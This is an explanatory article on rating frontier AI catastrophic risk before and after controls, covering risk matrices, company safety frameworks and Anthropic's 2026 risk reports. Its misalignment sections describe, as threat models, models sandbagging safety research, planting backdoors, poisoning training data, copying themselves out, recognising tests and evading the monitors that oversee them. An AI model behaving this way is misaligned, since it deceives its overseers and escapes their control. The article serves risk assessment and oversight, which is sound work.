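# Scoring catastrophic risks from frontier AI before and after controls

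## What a risk register records before and after controls

A risk register is a table in which an organisation lists the events that could do serious harm, with a score for each event, the measures in place against it and the name of the person who has to manage it. Government departments, banks, hospitals and engineering firms keep them. Risk managers call the measures controls, which include anything meant to make a harmful event less likely or less harmful, from a locked door to an insurance policy. Many registers give two scores for every risk. The inherent score rates the risk as if there were no controls, and the residual score rates it with the controls in place. The difference between the scores is how much the assessor thinks the controls reduce the risk.

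Scoring the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, requires the same two judgements. A model may be able to help a malicious user make a biological weapon. Its developer may have trained it to refuse such requests and may run filters around it. Any estimate of the danger then depends on what the model could do without these controls and on how much they reduce the risk. A shop can check how well its locks and cameras work against last year's thefts, but AI developers have no record of past catastrophes, so their residual scores depend mostly on what people believe about the controls.

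### What the residual score assumes

*The Orange Book* (2004), a risk manual for government departments from HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, includes a small example register for a train journey to an important meeting. Missing the train has high impact and high likelihood before controls. The traveller plans to catch the train before the one needed, which reduces the likelihood to low but leaves the impact high. The traveller also checks for engineering works beforehand and arranges some flexibility with the people at the meeting, which lowers both the likelihood and the impact of delays from the works. Nobody can control severe weather, so its scores are the same before and after controls, and the traveller plans telephone conferencing as a fallback.

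The glossary of the same manual defines residual risk as the exposure that remains after action to manage the risk, "making the assumption that the action is effective". The low likelihood in the first row therefore assumes that the traveller gets up in time, and the register has no column to record whether this happens.

According to HM Treasury, an organisation that does not record the inherent score alongside the residual score will not know its exposure if a control fails. The inherent score also helps identify wasted spending, since a risk that was tolerable before controls may not need any money spent on it.

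The current edition of the UK government's *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, updated in June 2025, does not define inherent or residual risk and refers only to the risk remaining after controls. It is also more cautious, warning that even careful controls "might not produce the intended or expected outcomes" and can introduce new risks. It says departments should monitor whether their controls operate as intended, but it leaves the method to each department and has no rule for how much a score should rise when monitoring finds a weak control.

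Bank regulation uses "residual risk" to mean almost the opposite. In *Residual Risk*, a chapter of the Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook for British banks, the term means the risk that techniques for reducing credit losses "prove less effective than expected". The Treasury's definition assumed this would not happen, but banks must address the risk through written policies.

The assumption matters because decisions depend on the residual score. The New Zealand government's *ICT Risk Management Guidance* advises organisations to use a risk's residual rating to decide who has the authority to accept it. A generous assessment of the controls lowers that rating and can move the decision from senior leaders to people below them.

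The credit given for controls may rest on little evidence. In one commercial example, TrustArc's *Data Processing Residual Risk*, a help page for privacy software, defines the residual score as the inherent score minus "control effectiveness". The software calculates effectiveness from a questionnaire. Each answer earns 0 to 4 points, and the software divides the average by 4, so answers worth 4, 3 and 2 points give an effectiveness of 0.75. More favourable answers lower the residual score, and the formula has no separate term for whether anyone has tested the controls.

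### The five-by-five matrix

An assessor usually reaches either score by rating likelihood and impact separately, then finding the cell where the two ratings meet on a grid. HM Treasury treated a three-by-three grid as the minimum and noted that many organisations use five by five, with likelihood running from "rare" to "almost certain". Readers interpret such words differently. The UK's national register instead ties each step to a range of percentages. The register is the public version of a classified National Security Risk Assessment. Its current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared in July 2026.

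The matrix below takes its bands from the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Each cell shows likelihood multiplied by impact, as is common in company registers. The guide only plots risks on the grid and does not multiply the scores, a method that has flaws.

| Impact | Likelihood 1 (under 0.2%) | Likelihood 2 (0.2–1%) | Likelihood 3 (1–5%) | Likelihood 4 (5–25%) | Likelihood 5 (over 25%) |
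|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Catastrophic | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 Significant | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 Moderate | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 Limited | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The likelihood scale is logarithmic, with each band covering chances roughly five times as high as the band before it. The percentages give the chance that the event happens at least once in five years for accidents and natural hazards, and in two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. Assessors rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For example, a pandemic from an unknown pathogen has an impact score of 5 and a likelihood score of 4.

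Assessors also give each score a confidence rating, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the method page for the 2023 edition. The rating reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that might change the assessment. Each risk's chart shows the rating as lines extending from the plotted dot. A score recorded only as a single product, such as 15, does not show how confident the assessors are.

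The UK's national risk register does not give AI its own cell on the grid. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a continuous long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses chronic risks by a separate method. Officials responsible for other risks must show how AI contributes to them, for instance by making cyber attacks faster. The register's scale can be used to rate an AI catastrophe, but the register contains no official rating of one.

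### How large a catastrophe is

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) lists more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties, or economic costs in the tens of billions of pounds as example indicators for its top impact band. These indicators come from a wider assessment of seven dimensions, including essential services, security and the environment, which are combined into one impact score. Assessors look mainly at harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. The 2026 edition seems to use the same scale, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a "moderate" rating with the same ceilings as the 2025 table, 200 deaths and 400 casualties.

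Legislators writing rules for frontier AI have set a much lower threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The definition lists the kinds of incident that count, including expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, but gives no percentage for likelihood.

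On the UK's indicators, 51 deaths would reach only the third band, "moderate", which runs from 41 to 200 deaths. A billion dollars of damage, or some hundreds of millions of pounds, falls in the same band. Fifty-one serious injuries without a death would fall one band lower. An incident can therefore be a catastrophe under Californian law but only moderate on the British scale, so a claim that "catastrophic risk is low" covers far more events under the Californian threshold than under the British one.

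### Risk compared with what

The word "inherent" is similarly loose. Strictly, it means the risk with no controls at all, which is hard to picture for an AI system. Refusal training changes the model itself, so the version without it is a different model, one that the public normally never uses. Assessors would also have to imagine a world without police forces, hospitals, or laboratory suppliers who vet their customers, because these are controls outside the company.

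In practice, assessors often start with today's controls in place and ask what further controls would add. The national register takes much the same approach. For attacks, the Cabinet Office explains, assessors weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, which already depends on its defences. The government's guide to the 2026 edition also attributes some of that edition's changes to official efforts to prevent and deter threats. The published score therefore reflects existing controls and is not strictly an inherent score, although it comes before any further action a reader of the register might take. Two AI developers could likewise publish different "inherent" ratings for equally dangerous models because they started from different sets of existing controls.

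A separate choice is whether to score absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the whole chance of the harmful event, while marginal risk is the part that the model adds compared with a world without it. Suppose that a group has a 1% chance each year of carrying out an attack with textbooks and a search engine, and a 3% chance if it also has help from a model without safeguards. The absolute risk is 3% and the marginal risk is two percentage points. Perfect safeguards on the model would reduce the absolute risk only to 1%, because the group could still use the textbooks and search engine. Californian law is closer to the marginal view, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

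Marginal risk is a fairer measure than absolute risk of what one developer is responsible for, but it depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline includes rival models, five companies with equally dangerous products can each report a marginal risk near zero, even though the absolute risk is well above its level before any of them released a model, so a government planning hospital beds needs the absolute figure.

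### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company offers a frontier model to the public. Its risk register contains one threat pathway, which is a sequence of steps from an AI system to a catastrophe. In this pathway, a malicious user gets technical help from the model over several weeks, builds a weapon and releases it, killing 10,000 people. Without the company's controls, but with the police and other outside defences still in place, the chance of this event is 2% a year. This figure includes only attacks that could not succeed without the model.

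The company has three controls:

- Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests.
- A blocking classifier, a separate model, reads inputs and outputs and stops those it judges dangerous.
- Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations, so that staff can close the account.

HM Treasury would have called the first two controls preventive. Monitoring resembles what the Treasury called a detective control, which finds an undesirable outcome after it has happened and so suits only losses an organisation can accept. Nobody can accept 10,000 deaths, so monitoring counts as reducing this risk only if staff close the account before the user learns enough to build the weapon.

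The company's register gives each control a failure probability of 10%, meaning that it misses one case in ten. Out of 1,000 attempts that would otherwise succeed, 100 get past the refusal training, 10 of those get past the classifier, and one gets past the monitoring. On the assumption that the controls fail independently of one another, the yearly chance becomes:

2% × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002%

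That is 1 in 50,000, where it was 1 in 50 before.

The assessor has to convert the two figures to the two-year period for malicious acts before placing them on the UK grid. A yearly chance of 2% becomes about 4%, which is in the third likelihood band, and 0.002% becomes 0.004%, which is well within the lowest band. Ten thousand deaths put the impact at 5 in both cases. The inherent score is therefore 5 × 3 = 15 and the residual score is 5 × 1 = 5. Over the five years that the register uses for accidents, the chance before controls would be nearly 10%, and the inherent score would be 20 instead of 15.

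The ambiguity in "inherent" can also cause an error here. If whoever supplied the 2% meant the model as sold, with its refusal training already in place, the calculation counts the effect of that training twice. The correct residual figure would be 0.02%, ten times the calculated one, but the register would show the same score of 5.

A residual chance this small could affect whether the register includes the risk. A method paper for the National Security Risk Assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, sets a general entry requirement of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the coming year. The example, at 2 in 100,000, only just passes. An attack can also qualify if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable. Without such evidence, an assessor who believed that the monitoring missed 4%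 of cases instead of 10% could drop the risk from the assessment, because its estimated chance would fall below the threshold.

The model and the attacker are the same in both scores. The second score is lower only because 10% was entered three times in a column of the register, so whether the reduction is justified depends on the evidence for those three figures.

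## How AI developers rate catastrophic risk in their published reports

AI developers rarely publish anything as explicit as a register with a failure probability for each control. Most describe their method in a frontier safety framework, a policy that names the catastrophic risks the company monitors and the measures it plans to take against them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then.

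One of the twelve frameworks has a scheme similar to the five-by-five matrix. It scores each hazard from 1 to 64 based on likelihood, severity and observability, which is roughly how easily people would notice the hazard. The scheme probably multiplies three ratings on four-point scales, since 64 is 4 × 4 × 4.

AI developers use thresholds more often than scores. A company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. The company promises stronger controls for any model that has the capability.

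### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management group, compared the frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. By that standard, a company should start by stating the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then set paired thresholds for two kinds of indicator. Key risk indicators measure how dangerous a model is, for instance by its score on a test, and key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work. When a model reaches the threshold for danger, the safeguards must reach the matching threshold. The company should also use risk modelling to show why this keeps the residual risk below the accepted level. The pairs serve much the same purpose as the two scores in a register, but they require the company to measure its controls, while a register may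 contain only an opinion of them.

The researchers turned this ideal into 65 weighted criteria and scored all twelve frameworks on each, giving a quotation and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practices found among the twelve. The ceiling was 54% overall but varied by area.

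| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The top score is lowest in risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how a company sets a tolerable level of risk and measures its models and safeguards against it. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company reporting an increase in risk.

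Few frameworks include a way to challenge a rating. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, whose job in other high-risk industries includes resisting commercial pressure. Most companies also scored near zero for committing to look for unknown risks, which would otherwise never enter a risk register.

These percentages measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The scoring involved judgement, and the benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. Some companies have since revised their frameworks.

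### Ratings before and after controls at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI once used both of the scores found in a risk register, one before mitigations and one after. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 rated each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical at both stages. The company could release only models that scored medium or below after mitigations.

The April 2025 revision replaced the paired scores with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Under it, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold, then separately judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough.

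The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows a similar sequence. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable.

Both companies therefore rate something close to inherent risk, although capability is only one part of likelihood. After controls, they decide only whether the safeguards are sufficient, instead of scoring the risk again on the same scale. Outsiders can see that decision but not how much the companies think the safeguards reduce the risk.

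### Anthropic's ratings in February and August 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rates the risk that remains after controls but not the risk before them. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) describes what the company's models can do, then the company's safeguards, and then gives one overall verdict in words for each threat model, Anthropic's term for a broad category of danger. The verdicts cover all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff can use. The company plans a new edition every three to six months.

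Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It says it does not use the definition in Californian law, which has a much lower threshold.

The table shows how the ratings changed. The August rating for misalignment comes from Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The other August ratings come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

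| Threat model | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February): a model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research: models speed up research enough to upset the balance of power or escape human control | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons: small groups with few resources obtain them | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
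| Novel chemical and biological weapons: better-resourced groups create something far worse than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible |

Anthropic treated the two kinds of weapon as a single threat model in August, so both rows show the same rating.

Part of the rise between the columns is a correction to the February rating. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic reclassified the February risk from "very low" to "low" in the August chapter on weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company had meanwhile found its biological filters had been off for many contractors' chats. The February rating had counted those filters as a safeguard.

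Risk can also rise without changing a verbal rating. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic called the risk from a newer model, Mythos Preview, very low but higher than for previous models. A register that recorded only the category would not have shown the increase.

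Anthropic also changed the thresholds it uses alongside the ratings. Its threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that significantly help attackers. By August it covered only models that can functionally replace scarce human expertise, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to treat the removal of the expertise barrier as the main scenario, but worried about considering only that scenario. His earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic can change the policy behind the reports at any time, so outsiders have to trust it to use that freedom well.

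Each chapter also discusses marginal and absolute risk. Anthropic defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems. It defines absolute risk, unusually, as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This absolute risk does not shrink when other developers' systems are equally dangerous, but the actual risk could be higher if a competitor has weaker safeguards. The February summary gives one rating for each threat model and does not rate marginal and absolute risk separately.

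### The numbers behind one "low"

Anthropic does not define "low" or "very low" as a range of probabilities, but in August it did give some estimates for novel weapons, which Mowshowitz sets out. Anthropic put the chance that any one threat actor tries to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%. It put the chance that a successfully developed weapon is used, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Its estimates for the catastrophe as a whole ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

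The arithmetic shows an assumption about the number of actors. Multiplying the upper figures gives:

10% × 10% × 20% = 0.2%, or 1 in 500

Multiplying the lower figures gives:

1% × 1% × 5% = 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000

Both ends of the overall range are ten times these products, which is consistent with about ten threat actors, each with the same chances. Doubling the number of actors would roughly double the risk.

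Over the UK grid's two-year period, the upper estimate becomes about 0.4% and the lower about 0.001%. With the highest impact rating, the upper estimate scores 10 and the lower scores 5. Anthropic's single word covers both estimates, although they differ by a factor of 400.

Mowshowitz thinks that even the upper estimate, equivalent to 0.2% a year, is too low for a world without AI. He especially doubts the estimated chance of use, given the history of accidents. He also points out that people are more likely to make an attempt if they expect to succeed, so a model that makes success easier would raise two of the three figures.

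### How Anthropic breaks down misalignment risk

Anthropic's August assessment of misalignment has a more formal structure. It is meant to estimate the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations after mitigations. Apart from honest mistakes, a computation counts as misaligned if it could influence a model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for example because it was unethical or illegal.

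The assessment concentrates on eight pathways through which a model could do harm. These include sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on safety research, planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, undermining decisions in governments, copying itself to outside computers, and continuing to run inside the company without permission. The argument in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 7 is that this threat modelling is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. If both are right, the main task is to estimate the risk from misalignment that arises by itself and does harm through the eight pathways.

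Anthropic divides this covered risk into three parts:

- Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists, for instance because it has seen examples.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect behaviour across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing would probably reveal it.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under particular conditions, which tests could miss.

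The two unknown parts include only misalignment severe enough to contribute to one of the pathways. The total is then a sum:

covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Each part is a product of three terms:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

Multiplying probability by harm gives something like an inherent score, and the last term brings it down to a residual score. If controls prevented 90% of the harm, for example, the unmitigated fraction would be 0.1. Anthropic does not supply such numbers. It gives judgements in words:

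| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Fraction left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

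For known misalignment, Anthropic's case is that the misalignment it has observed is mild and that it can stop anything worse. For unknown pervasive misalignment, its case rests almost entirely on low probability, because Anthropic does not claim that the harm would be small and makes only a weak claim that controls would limit it. Mowshowitz rejects even that weak claim, arguing that if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would already have failed to detect it and so would be unlikely to have mitigated it.

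He accepts that the equations are true, but doubts that they help much when nobody can measure the terms. With the equations, readers can at least find the judgement that a critic disagrees with, which a single overall verdict would hide.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments. Its experience with earlier models suggests that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", as does its alignment assessment, which tests for undesirable goals and behaviour. Its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and its examination of the training process each suggest that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from these arguments that it is "very unlikely". A conclusion can be stronger than each argument for it if the arguments are reasonably independent, but it deserves less confidence if they all rely on the same assumption.

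Claim 5 also depends on a chain of arguments. For reversible harm from models used inside the company, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts, that some of these would take place where monitors operate, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then stop the harm. Anthropic makes separate arguments for sandbagging, irreversible harm and use by customers.

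Each step needs its own evidence. Mowshowitz doubts the detection step in particular, because Anthropic noticed unintended internet access in its own evaluations only in a retrospective review. Monitoring also does not cover some internal use, so the chance of catching an attempt depends partly on where a model makes it.

### How much depends on Claim 1

Most of the entries in the table rely on Claim 1, which is not in the table itself. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. The evidence is that models tested poorly at reasoning without writing down their steps, keeping information out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave.

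The other claims use Claim 1 in several ways:

- Claim 2 treats known misalignment as fairly mild because Anthropic has found no sign of a hidden, more dangerous form.
- Claim 3 treats the absence of pervasive misalignment in earlier models and in tests as evidence that it does not exist.
- Claim 4 makes a weaker version of the same argument for context-dependent misalignment.
- Claims 5 and 6 assume that Anthropic has a reasonable chance of noticing harmful behaviour in time to stop it.

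A model with strong covert capabilities could be dangerous and still produce the same clean test results. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the assessment that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. It acknowledges elsewhere that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that an assessor is 95% confident in Claim 1. If it is true, the chance of unknown severe pervasive misalignment is 0.1%. If it is false, the tests provide little reassurance and the chance is 5%. The overall chance is:

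(95% × 0.1%) + (5% × 5%) = 0.095% + 0.25% = 0.345%

Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false. More tests that a covert model could pass would reduce only the 0.095%. Reducing the rest would require better evidence for Claim 1. The calculation also understates the problem, since a model that could deceive the tests might also evade the monitors, which would increase the fraction of harm left unmitigated.

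The evidence for Claim 1 comes largely from tests that models may recognise as tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic says models may recognise evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this awareness are imperfect. A model could also underperform on purpose, so a poor score on a test of covert reasoning does not prove that it lacks the ability. Mowshowitz is sceptical of some of the evidence but thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now. He expects it to become less true as models improve.

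### Why Anthropic chose "low"

Anthropic rated the risk "low", although it wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web interpreted the change to "low" as a response to uncertainty, not to new evidence about the size of the risk.

Uncertainty and evidence are hard to separate here. The incidents gave Anthropic reason to doubt that it understood its models and controls as well as it had thought, though they did not show that a catastrophe was close. Several of the claims assume that understanding, so doubts about it should affect the risk estimate. Anthropic has no separate confidence rating like the one in the UK's national register. It expressed its doubts by raising the risk rating, so "low" now includes both the estimated risk and an allowance for error in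 that estimate.

Mowshowitz supports the higher rating but finds a flaw in the suggestion that "very low" was still justified. Claim 8 rates one component of the total risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". The total cannot be smaller than one of its components, so it must be at least "low" too. This assumes that Anthropic uses "low" in the same sense for both, which is hard to check without numerical definitions.

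Mowshowitz also disputes Claim 7, on which the whole decomposition depends. He considers the eight pathways plausible and useful, but does not think that ruling them out rules out all others. Anthropic chose the pathways and then explained why each was under control, so its success with them is weak evidence about pathways it has not thought of. He suggests that the list would be better evidence if it resembled a held-out test, with dangers that the company had not specifically prepared for. His main example of an omission is incidental harm, where a model damages systems while pursuing some other aim.

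### Reviews by a model and by outsiders

Anthropic gave Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, access to internal documents and asked it to judge the honesty of the August report. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, the review found the report mostly candid but identified three problems: one section was more reassuring than the full record justified, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

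The specific criticisms are useful because people with access to the same records can check them. The general endorsement is weaker evidence because Anthropic trained the reviewer, and if Claim 1 were false, the reviewer might also be able to mislead the company.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments. After reviewing the 2025 pilot, it examined Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which gave the same "very low but not negligible" rating as the company-wide report of February. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy and other materials. METR assessed whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. It found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, although more analysis would have improved the report in places. METR also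 reviewed a version it received on 3 March.

A review of this kind can find errors in an argument, but its value depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August misalignment chapter for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, also had the power to request an external review of the report but had not used it, according to Mowshowitz.

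METR had much more access when it examined automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that the February rating for this threat had rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because models already reached top scores on most of the relevant tests. By August, Anthropic also had a test called CoBench, which measures how many problems from the company's own past research a model can diagnose. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2, an internal-only model, scored 62.8%, below the 85% that Anthropic thought would indicate a full substitute for its research staff.

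Anthropic also has a threshold for this threat, which a model crosses when automation doubles the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to speed up the work. The company treats crossing it as an early warning, not as proof that a catastrophe is near. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The rating could therefore be right even if Anthropic was wrong about the threshold. If a company reported only the rating, readers would not learn that a model might already have crossed the threshold.

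The outside reviewers disagree on how to rate misalignment risk. In a heading of a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarized METR as questioning Anthropic's methodology but affirming that risk is low. He is inclined to call the risk from misalignment "medium", two steps above the "very low" that Anthropic thought its arguments could support. He still considers a near-term catastrophe unlikely, so part of the disagreement may be about what the ratings mean. Readers cannot tell how much, because the ratings have no probabilities attached.

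## What happens when likelihood and severity scores are multiplied

When a company scores its risks from 1 to 25, the two ratings behind each score are only ranks. They put risks in order but don't measure the gaps between them, so the scores are less precise than they seem beside Anthropic's "low". An event with a likelihood rating of 4 is more likely than one with a rating of 2, but not necessarily twice as likely. On the UK scale, it could be anywhere from 5 to 125 times as likely.

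Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that ranks show only whether one thing is more or less than another. Multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, where doubling the number doubles the quantity. Replacing words like "high" and "moderate" with numbers makes multiplication look reasonable, though nobody would multiply the words themselves.

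The numbers themselves are a matter of choice. Krisper lists several labelling schemes, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Both put the five ranks in the same order, but their products can disagree:

| Risk | Likelihood rank | Impact rank | Product with labels 1 to 5 | Product with labels 1 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe | Lowest | Highest | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 16 = 16 |
| Less rare, moderate harm | Second lowest | Middle | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

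The catastrophe comes second under one scheme and first under the other, although nothing about either risk has changed.

### Cox's results

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics of the coloured grids that many organisations use to set priorities. He found that a typical matrix can reliably rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which he called range compression, and it can also give the smaller of two risks a higher rating.

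Risk matrices can rank risks in the wrong order partly because of their geometry, as Eight to Late's 2009 blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains. If risk is likelihood times impact, points with the same risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a larger impact needs a smaller likelihood to give the same product. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges, which cannot follow these curves. A lower-rated cell will therefore often contain points with a higher risk than some points in a neighbouring, higher-rated cell.

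Cox set three conditions for a matrix with red, yellow and green cells to be minimally consistent. Every red risk should be larger than every green one. A small increase in likelihood and impact should not move a risk straight from green to red. Risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes. On a three-by-three grid with evenly spaced scales, only one colouring meets these conditions. The cell with the highest likelihood and impact is red, every cell with the lowest likelihood or the lowest impact is green, and the rest are yellow.

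A rare catastrophe is therefore rated green however high its impact score. This makes sense if the impact scale has a maximum, since a small chance of a limited loss is a small risk, but not for AI catastrophes if the top impact band has no upper limit.

Cox's most serious result concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe his example, a two-by-two matrix for risks that all follow the rule:

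likelihood = z − severity

A risk is "low" if both ratings are low and "medium" if only one is. Suppose that z is 0.75 and that each scale changes from low to high at 0.5. Three risks on the line would then be:

| Severity | Likelihood | Matrix rating | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

With these numbers, every "medium" risk on the line is smaller than every "low" one. Using the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would therefore always give the wrong answer, whereas tossing a coin would give the right one half the time.

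A register that covers all the harms of an AI model probably has a similar pattern. Scams are common and each one harms few people, while a biological weapons attack would be rare and could kill thousands. Vatanpour and colleagues expect the pattern in many fields, because good risk management makes the most serious hazards less frequent.

They also tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data on how common each was and their own ratings of severity. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still put the higher calculated risks in the higher category. It misordered risks only after they added four invented infections from a curve fitted to the data. A negative correlation can therefore cause the reversal Cox described, but doesn't always. The original data did show range compression, with risks in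 the "low" category differing by a factor of 1,000.

### Two examples with AI risks

The invented events below use the UK's bands for likelihood and deaths. Each likelihood covers a two-year period, and expected deaths are the likelihood multiplied by the death toll.

| Event | Likelihood | Deaths | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on hospital systems | 20% (band 4) | 50 (band 3) | 12 | 10 |
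| AI-assisted release of a pathogen, small outbreak | 0.9% (band 2) | 1,100 (band 5) | 10 | 9.9 |
| The same, large outbreak | 0.9% (band 2) | 10,000 (band 5) | 10 | 90 |
| The same, global pandemic | 0.9% (band 2) | 1 billion (band 5) | 10 | 9 million |

The hospital attack has a higher score than the large outbreak but only a ninth of the expected deaths. Even at the top of its likelihood and severity bands, with a 25% chance of 200 deaths, the attack's expected toll would be 50, still fewer than the outbreak's.

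Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably have the highest frequency rating, so the ten-pound leak ranks higher. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

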